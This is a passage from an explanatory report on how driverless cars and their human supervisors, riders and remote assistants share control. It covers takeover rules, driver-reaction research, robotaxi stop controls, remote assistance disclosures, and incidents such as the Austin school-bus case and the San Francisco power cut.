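The system may weaken or ignore a driver's input that it predicts will cause an imminent collision, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. The regulation's introduction nevertheless says that the driver can override the system "at any time". In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" there, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The exceptions make sense when a startled driver steers towards a lorry. They are harder to defend if the software has detected a lorry that isn't there, since the driver then loses authority because of the error they are trying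 to correct.

### When the system asks the driver to take over

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver does nothing, the sequence is as follows:

1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Films and games on the built-in screens stop. The car keeps driving and may slow down.
2. After four seconds at most, the warning becomes more insistent and must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
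3. Ten seconds after the request, at the earliest, the car begins a minimal-risk stop with its hazard lights on. It aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
4. The car stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The system then switches off, and the car does not move again without manual input.

The driver can take over at any point before the car has stopped. The system hands over control only when the driver has taken hold of the wheel and the car has confirmed that they are attentive, or when the driver overrides the system as described above. After a stop, the driver cannot switch the system back on until they have restarted the car.

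Before a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must ask the person to take over early enough that it can still stop in time. At 130 kilometres per hour, it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, so it must ask more than half a kilometre ahead. For an unplanned event, such as a fallen load, the car asks as soon as it detects the problem, but under the deadline rule it must be able to brake for a blocked lane without the person's help. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately.

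The ten-second minimum wait prevents the car from ending a handover attempt too soon, but it doesn't limit how long the car may continue without a response from the driver.

The car also has to check that the driver is available before it needs to hand over control. It makes a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, then makes a takeover request within 15 seconds of the warning starting.

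Each successful check lets the car keep driving itself for a limited time. Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after the car has found both signs. A system that uses all the time the regulation allows would continue for 30 seconds, warn for 15, wait for ten and then brake for nine. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour would stop after 64 seconds, having covered more than two kilometres. A good eye-tracking system could react much sooner, because the regulation lets a system treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

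### How long drivers take

Researchers use "takeover time" for two measures. One is the time until the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button, which is close to a reflex and varies little between situations. The other is the time until the driver deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, uses the second. Researchers typically count steering or braking as deliberate once the steering angle passes two degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel.

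A meta-analysis by Zhang and others (2019) covers 129 studies with 520 average takeover times. These averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from road tests, the mean was only 1.14 seconds. The people at the wheel in those tests were employed to watch the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

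In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, Körber and others (2016) gave 72 younger and older people in a driving simulator an urgent takeover request in different amounts of traffic. Some were talking on the phone. The table shows the average time in seconds to the first deliberate input.

| Traffic | Younger, no task | Younger, on the phone | Older, no task | Older, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
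| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Traffic slowed people's takeovers by about a second, while age and the phone made little difference. But in another experiment, in which drivers were reading and the request to take over was not urgent, older drivers took 4.33 seconds on average and younger ones took 3.61.

Some drivers take much longer than average to take over. The standard deviation for the older readers was 1.84 seconds, so someone two standard deviations slower than average would need eight seconds. Takeover times also have a long tail on the slow side, so there are more such people than a bell curve would predict. When there was no urgency, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car might have begun to stop before the slowest of those drivers took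 over.

A longer warning helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues find that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse again when they have far too much. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The review proposes a period that adapts to the driver:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

A car could adjust how long it gives a driver to take back control, for example five seconds for a driver looking at the road and fifteen for one reading a novel. The time needed is hard to predict, however, because the drivers who most need extra time are also the ones whose times vary most. For now, a fixed minimum time, followed by a safe stop if the driver has not taken over, seems the better rule, provided that the car can stop safely where it is.

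Drivers do not regain good control as soon as they make a deliberate input. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Someone who takes over within three seconds may therefore drive worse than usual for the next half-minute.

Recordings from real roads show a similar gap between taking control and resolving the danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of level 2 cars and analysed 6,206 in which the driver only kept to the lane or followed another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged. A log that records only the moment of disengagement would therefore make many of these drivers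 look slower than they were.

In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. The researchers compared the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in the five seconds before and after disengagement. It was lower afterwards in 78.5% of cases, and when drivers braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average. A safety calculation therefore has to include the period after the person takes control. The results don't show that the drivers made things worse, because the researchers had selected cases in which the gap was already shrinking, and a gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have removed the difference in speed.

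Wang and Zhou also modelled how people brake after taking over, then applied the model to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to intervene when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted a person would. Many overrides may therefore be ordinary disagreements about how to drive that arise before anything has gone wrong.

### Why supervision wears out attention

At level 2 the driver has to notice the problem without any request from the car, so their consent depends on constant attention. People are bad at this kind of watching. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report its rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after half an hour, and more still over the two-hour session. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) found the same decline in a simulated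 automated car. People whose only task was to watch for hazards missed more of them and reacted more slowly as a 40-minute drive went on.

As automation improves, drivers watch the road less and are less prepared to take over. They have a reason to watch when they must correct the car every few minutes, but they come to see watching as pointless after the car has handled a thousand junctions without their help.

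On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at a little over 40 miles per hour, and could have stopped in about 40 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was designed to wait one second before braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

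The operator had been looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one, so nobody else was in the car to notice the distraction. A camera recorded the operator, but the company rarely checked such recordings. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's weak oversight and its failure to address complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

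### Whether monitoring can make consent real

The Tempe operator had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and full authority to use them. But for most of those 5.6 seconds nobody was supervising the car, so the operator's silence did not show continuing permission. The same is true of any level 2 driver who has stopped watching. Their consent is nominal, and its main practical effect may be to determine who is blamed.

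A car can check whether the driver is paying attention. Older systems measure the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and newer ones use a camera to follow the eyes and head. If the driver looks away for too long, the car warns them and eventually slows down or stops instead of taking their silence as consent.

Driver monitoring and warnings have worked unevenly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 level 2 systems in 2024, including their driver monitoring and warnings. It rated 11 as poor, two as marginal, one as acceptable and none as good. In another of its studies that year, 14 people drove a Tesla using Autopilot for about 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention warnings. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The drivers also learned to stop the warnings quickly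 with a small movement, which is weak evidence of where they were looking.

Camera checks are harder to satisfy this way, and they may soon matter more. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems. An April 2026 proposal reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would allow cars to operate without prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour.

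But even perfect eye tracking would not show whether a driver is ready to act. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but when the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, 21 of the drivers hit it while looking at it. Many had assumed that the car would avoid it.

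Monitoring can show that consent is missing, since a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a phone can't be supervising, but it is much weaker evidence that consent is present. A manufacturer should be able to say what the car does when a driver who looks attentive fails to respond, not just that the driver was responsible.

### What a passenger's stop button triggers

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes the controls in a two-seat driverless taxi that has no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take over the steering.

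| What the rider does | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Touches "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | Stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can |
| Presses the Stop button between the ceiling lights | Pulls over in the same way, ends the ride and connects the rider to support staff |
| Pulls the door lever up completely | Releases the door, ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can |
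| Pulls the door lever lightly | Continues the ride |

The Stop button works more like a request than like the factory robot's emergency stop it resembles, because the driving software still decides when and where the car can stop. Tesla gives no time limit. According to the guide, pulling over may take longer on a highway, and at high speed even the door lever may lead to a pull-over instead of a stop in the lane. If the nearest safe place is 500 metres away, a car at 30 mph needs about 37 seconds to get there, ten times the revocation time calculated earlier for the remote supervisor's order to stop.

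Waymo offers riders a similar choice. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, when a rider taps "Pull over", the car looks for a safe place to stop unless the rider cancels. Support staff may call to check that everything is all right. Waymo also tells riders that the car may decide on its own to stop in the road if it judges that to be safest.

Giving passengers the slower stop makes sense because they often can't see what is behind the car, and a bored passenger could otherwise halt it in a fast lane. Tesla has given its own staff a quicker option. Teslarati reported that on an early robotaxi ride in Austin, a safety monitor in the passenger seat pressed "Stop in Lane" when the car seemed to have trouble with a delivery van that was parking.

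But looking for somewhere to pull over can itself be dangerous. In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed an exit and joined a highway where traffic was moving at 80 to 90 mph. It then slowed down while its screen showed a message that it was finding a safe place to pull over, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*.

Stopping can also be the wrong response when a rider feels threatened by people outside the car, because it may be safer to keep moving. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo points out that riders can call support or the police, change the destination or add a stop. These options give riders authority over the trip, but none lets them steer around a person blocking the road.

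Even a car without pedals sometimes has to confirm who is driving. The Cybercab has an on-screen joystick for emergencies, and first responders are supposed to call Tesla and show a badge before using it. In September 2026, a rider got in, found the joystick already on the screen, and tried to drive with it, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. Regulation 157 requires a car to check for a belted, attentive person in the driver's seat, but that check can't identify the driver when the controls are on a shared screen.

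### Whether a sleeping rider consents

A sleeping rider can't press a stop button. *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a July 2026 Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, reports that Austin's emergency services received 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there. Austin officials put San Francisco's number at 250 in 2025.

One Los Angeles rider, Ditto Kasendar, fell asleep on a six-minute trip. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. Remote staff can look through the cabin camera, but they can't physically wake a rider. If remote staff can't tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital. That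 would be about three of the 99, and nobody could have identified those three just from the riders' failure to respond.

The car treated Kasendar's silence during the trip as permission to continue, while the staff treated it afterward as a possible emergency. Both interpretations are reasonable. Kasendar had consented to the journey by booking it (mission consent), and falling asleep does not cancel that consent any more than it would in an ordinary taxi.

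A sleeping rider can't veto what the car does, so the operator can't count the stop button as a safeguard on that trip, and the car has to be safe without it. Silence is also a poor basis for anything the rider did not agree to at the start. If a car leaves its planned route for a fast highway, or is about to continue after a collision, a rider who says nothing may be content, frightened, asleep or hurt. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, the company takes the cautious view after a collision and calls 911 if nobody in the car responds to its staff.

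Operators could ask riders to confirm every few minutes that they are awake, much as a locomotive's alerter checks on the engineer. If a rider doesn't answer, a member of staff could look through the cabin camera while the car drives on, which would be more sensible than stopping. Passengers, unlike the engineer, aren't there to drive, and many take a taxi late at night because they are too tired or drunk to do so. Stopping whenever one of them failed to answer would leave sleeping people at the roadside, and most of the resulting emergency calls would be false alarms. Staff might also find the rare passenger who has fallen ill early in a long ride, whom nobody might otherwise check on until the car arrives.

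## What remote staff do for robotaxis and driverless trucks

When nobody in a driverless car can take over, because the riders are asleep or the seats are empty, the car can send a question to an operations centre, where a person looks at the camera images and answers. The companies call this remote assistance and insist that it is not driving. Most of what the public knows about it comes from letters that seven US companies sent to Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026.

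The companies describe the job differently. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, with the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's staff do not watch any particular car and act only when a car sends a request.

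### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo robotaxi finds its lane blocked by a delivery van. In its letter to the senator, Waymo describes roughly this sequence:

1. The car sends a request for help. It may do so even when it could confidently continue without an answer.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question.
3. The ADS stays in control while it waits, and usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers.
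4. If it doesn't, the agent studies the scene and replies. Some requests only need a check that the cabin is clean or empty, while others need a path around an obstacle.
5. The ADS compares the reply with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Waymo says the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", including the network delay and the agent's thinking time. In its example of the fifth step, an agent suggested a path, but the car had detected a cyclist about to enter that path, so it waited until the road was clear.

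Other companies divide the work differently. A car from Motional, a robotaxi developer, typically stops, then sends a question and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded pick-up area. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, agents suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The company's system also blocks expired commands, so an old approval cannot set a vehicle moving.

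A reply from remote staff is advice if the car would have driven on without it, but when the car stands still until someone replies, the reply works as permission. The exchange is then a consent check.

However, the vehicle initiates this check. Waymo's description includes no one like the supervisor in the earlier robotaxi example, who sees fire hoses on a screen and withdraws permission. Tesla's staff cannot connect to a car whenever they like, because software assigns them to one that needs help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its fleet, but its staff give guidance only on request. Motional's agents may direct a car to a safe stop while they assess an emergency scene. If a car misjudges a situation with high confidence and doesn't request help, most of these arrangements give nobody outside the car a reason to check on it.

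### What the seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey's letter contained 14 questions, and his staff followed up by email. The table combines the companies' letters with the one-way delays that his office published.

| Company | Reported delay | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure | Give information and advice |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 at worst | Suggest or approve driving choices |
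| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to stop |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | No figure | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short way, take control at low speed |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Answer questions, suggest a path |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Assess the scene, suggest a path |

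These figures are hard to compare because some are medians, some are worst cases, and the companies may not have timed the same part of a message's transmission. The senator had asked how much time passes between a car's request and a person starting to deal with it, and between that person's input and the car acting on it. Most companies gave only the time a message spends in transit. In the letters, only Waymo gave an average for the whole exchange, and no company gave a worst case for it.

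A remote agent's thinking time far outweighs the network delay, so the senator's office seems to focus on the wrong figure when it worries that May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 ms may be too long for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. The worst case for the whole exchange would be much more informative, because it includes the time a car spends waiting for a free agent.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests is "not material", since its cars resolve most of them without help, and that the details would help competitors. But the senator had also asked what proportion of sessions end with a person changing the car's plan, and Waymo's first objection doesn't apply to that figure. Motional answered in part, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022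 and account for about 6% now. This shows that its software has learned to handle these obstacles, but not whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on how often its remote agents answer questions from its cars. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each answer took ten seconds and the agents never paused, they could give 4.2 million answers a week. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so the limit is about one answer per mile. The real rate must be well below that, because agents take breaks, wait for requests and spend longer on difficult ones.

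About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Its most experienced team, which deals with collisions and the police, is in the United States. Waymo retrains agents every six months and had an outside firm audit the programme in 2025. The other six companies use staff in the United States.

Working conditions also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's agents work just under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo judges its agents on "correctness and handling time". Those goals conflict when another ten seconds would help an agent interpret an unclear picture.

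### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction passed the bus while students were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

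The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

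The senator's office cites this case and asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might explain the error. Neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 ms. The car was stopped in front of a stopped bus, so a picture half a second old would have shown much the same scene. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No".

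The case is important because the car had already stopped correctly, and the consent check then made it less safe. Texas law required the car to stay where it was, so the safe response to doubt was to keep waiting, which would have briefly delayed an empty car.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update meant to fix how they behave around school buses. It said all of them had received the update by mid-November. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after the update. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools have documented six.

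We can't tell from one wrong answer how many of these violations people caused. The regulator describes a defect that could make the cars slow or stop for a bus and then pass it, which can happen without any human error. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. It has added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation, Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

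### A collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, another empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The girl had got out of a car queuing on the other side of the street and crossed quickly from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

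Remote staff played no part in the braking and could not have reacted fast enough. An attentive person might need five seconds to make a simple decision, and a car travelling at 17 mph covers 38 metres in that time. With firm braking, it can stop in about six metres.

The remote staff's work began after the collision. An agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. This was a slow decision well suited to a person, but it still affected safety, because somebody has to be certain that nobody is under the car before it moves.

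In San Francisco in 2023, a car from the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian, who was then trapped underneath. The car misclassified the collision and dragged her while trying to pull over. It had sent a crash alert to its operations centre but did not wait for a reply before moving.

### Whether assistants are really driving

The companies say that the person advises and the computer drives, so the computer is responsible for safety. Koopman rejects this distinction in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Remote assistants may have to interpret a traffic light, judge whether a shape is a person, or decide whether a car can cross into the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. Koopman argues that what matters is whether their decision can harm someone on the road, not whether they have a steering wheel.

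His main example is from January 2024, when a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. There were no reports of injuries.

In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) goes further and suggests that any assistance involving the vehicle's motion should probably count as driving. He also doubts that people can help quickly in a confusing scene. Ten seconds is a common allowance, but he thinks someone who has to work out what is going wrong might need 45 seconds or a minute.

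The companies reply that the ADS never gives up the driving task and will not follow dangerous advice. Zoox told the senator that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the assistant had seen outdated pictures. Aurora's trucks must remain safe if no one answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

In Santa Monica, the car braked in an emergency without waiting for anyone, which supports the companies on one point. Waymo's cyclist example supports them on the same point, because the ADS could detect the cyclist, compare the cyclist's path with the suggested one, and wait.

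The red light and school bus cases are different because the person supplied a fact that the car could not reliably check. A car can reject an answer that contradicts information it already has, but it often requests help because it lacks that information. It is therefore least protected against bad advice on the questions where it most needs help. In Austin, the car could still have braked for a child it detected, but the law requires drivers to stop for school buses because children may step out from where nobody can see them.

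Koopman is right, then, that some of these answers are safety-critical, but calling every assistant a driver would go too far. The agent in Austin could answer a question, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that they were watching the car afterwards or could brake when it set off. Someone with so little control shouldn't be blamed as if they were driving.

Sorting questions by the consequences of a wrong answer would be more useful. A wrong "yes" about the school bus would cause a short wait, while a wrong "no" could kill a child. The car could require two agents to agree before it leaves a stop that the law may require. If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in a hundred times, independently of the other, both would be wrong once in ten thousand times. The real improvement would be smaller because both agents would see the same blurred picture. Asking a second agent would also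 add to the workload.

Koopman proposes holding the manufacturer responsible whenever the computer is driving, even if it was following an assistant's bad advice. He warns that if assistants were liable for negligent answers, companies could use low-paid staff to absorb the blame for faulty software. He also wants states to require a suitable driving licence, documented training, records of who answered each request, and a workplace where the law can be enforced, all of which make sense whatever the job is called.

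### When every car asks at once

A company can staff an operations centre for an average day because cars in different streets usually need help at different times. But a power cut can turn off hundreds of traffic lights, and the cars that reach them may all need the same help at once.

If each of Waymo's 70 agents needs ten seconds per answer, together they can answer 420 requests a minute. If all 3,000 cars send one request a minute, the agents receive about seven times as many as they can handle.

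The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car does not send another request. At seven answers a second, the agents need 429 seconds to answer every car once. If each car drives for one minute between requests, it spends the other 369 seconds, or about six minutes, waiting. The table repeats the calculation for fewer cars and a slower answer. Thirty-five seconds is close to the time participants needed to clear a stopped shuttle bus in the experiment described earlier.

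| Cars affected | Time per answer | Answers per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | 10 s | 420 | 1 minute |
| 829 | 35 s | 120 | 6 minutes |
| 3,000 | 10 s | 420 | 6 minutes |
| 3,000 | 35 s | 120 | 24 minutes |

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that all 70 agents are free to help these cars, with no requests from other cities. But it also overstates demand, because few cars would meet a doubtful signal every minute.

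The figure of 829 comes from a power cut on 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and the late replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

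Waymo (2026) reported in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

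Waymo's cars recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, totaling at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to fetch the rest. Waymo points out that traffic jams and other drivers caused some of the stops, so the number overstates the effect of the confirmation checks.

San Francisco's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another disabled Waymo car held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes.

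The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times in about five hours, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, when empty cars would still have had to cross dark intersections to return. The city acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut using its records, but also says that many incidents went unrecorded because staff were busy.

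Waiting for permission at a dark traffic signal is cautious for one car, but hundreds of cars doing so can block the streets that ambulances need. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they cannot maintain a stable link to an agent, but during the outage a car could have a good link and still get no reply. Each request therefore needs its own time limit, after which the car moves out of the way if it can do so safely. Aurora has a requirement of this kind for its trucks.

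Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This replaces many separate approvals with one general instruction, much like mission consent, and should shorten the queue considerably. But if the instruction is wrong, every car in the region can make the same mistake, whereas a wrong answer from one agent affects a single car.

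Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more people or transfer requests to another centre. Koopman lists the ability to add staff quickly among the basic requirements for robotaxis. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Reuters the outage showed the need to regulate remote operations.

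A larger fleet may make it easier for remote staff to handle a local power cut. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At one agent for every 43 cars, Waymo would need about 465 agents, and a power cut in a single city would affect a smaller share of the fleet than it does now. The larger pool of agents would not help if the fleet grew mainly in one region, or if Waymo reduced the number of agents per car as its software improved.

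### When a person outside the car does drive

A remote driver is part of the control loop, so they need a continuous view and can handle only one vehicle at a time.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla reports that its staff may take direct control of a car, as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph, and the ADS has to grant them access. Tesla's letter also mentions a slightly stricter requirement that the car be at a standstill when direct control begins. The purpose is to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it.

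At 10 mph the car travels 2.2 metres in half a second, so a half-second delay is manageable on a clear road but not next to a pedestrian. Tesla limits acceleration and checks connection quality first. It published no delay figure, although it has more reason to do so than companies whose staff only give advice.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a fast lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

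Germany's federal transport ministry has written detailed rules for remote driving on public roads. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It leaves the country's separate rules for automated and autonomous vehicles unchanged.

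Under the ordinance, the remote person is legally the driver while they steer the vehicle or are supposed to. They must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years, work for the vehicle's keeper and be located in Germany. Their training must cover the causes and effects of delay. They may not drive a second vehicle at the same time or transport dangerous goods. Each vehicle also needs a permit from the federal motor authority, and the local authority must approve the area where it drives.

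The central technical condition concerns delay. The ordinance adds the time from camera to screen to the time a command takes to reach the steering or brakes. If the sum exceeds 0.2 seconds, the system has to warn the driver and calculate a lower speed:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / total delay in seconds

At the new, lower speed, the vehicle travels no farther during the longer delay than it did in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. For a vehicle originally travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, that distance is 2.8 metres.

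| Total delay | New speed for a vehicle at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.20 s | 50 km/h |
| 0.25 s | 40 km/h |
| 0.30 s | 33 km/h |
| 0.50 s | 20 km/h |

The German definition of delay excludes the time the steering takes to move, so the delay of the research car in Luxembourg would be about 230 ms. The car would have to slow from 50 to about 44 kilometres per hour.

A weakness of the formula is that it depends on the vehicle's initial speed. A vehicle travelling at 80 kilometres per hour may still cover 4.4 metres during the delay, compared with 1.7 metres at 30. The driver therefore has to judge whether that distance is acceptable in the traffic. To help, the workstation must display the current delay and the estimated stopping distance, including the driver's reaction time.

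*Germany*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds that the vehicle needs automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and an emergency stop switch for its occupants. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

The ordinance also requires each keeper to commission an independent study of how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers. The keeper must send the authorities interim results every year and a final report after three years.

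## How a vehicle stops when permission or contact is lost

Under Regulation 157, a vehicle making a minimal-risk stop should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a robotaxi travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when its permission runs out needs 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres to stop. It is then stationary in a lane where other drivers arrive at 67 mph. If the car is empty, only the driving software can steer and brake during those 7.5 seconds, so the software has to keep some authority after the person has withdrawn permission.

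### From the trigger to the recovery crew

The sequence is much the same whether a sensor has failed, the link to the operations centre has dropped, a permission lease has expired or the car has reached the edge of its operational design domain.

1. The car detects the trigger through a fault monitor, a timer or its map.
2. It works out whether it can finish the trip in a reduced form, for example more slowly or only on side streets.
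3. If it can't, it picks a stopping place that it can reach with the equipment still working.
4. It switches on its hazard lights, then steers and brakes to that place.
5. Once stationary, it selects Park and applies the parking brake.
6. It reports its position and condition, and stays there until a person releases it or fetches it.

For the second and third steps, the robotaxi company Cruise used a scale of five "degraded states", which appears in an investigation report it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

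| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
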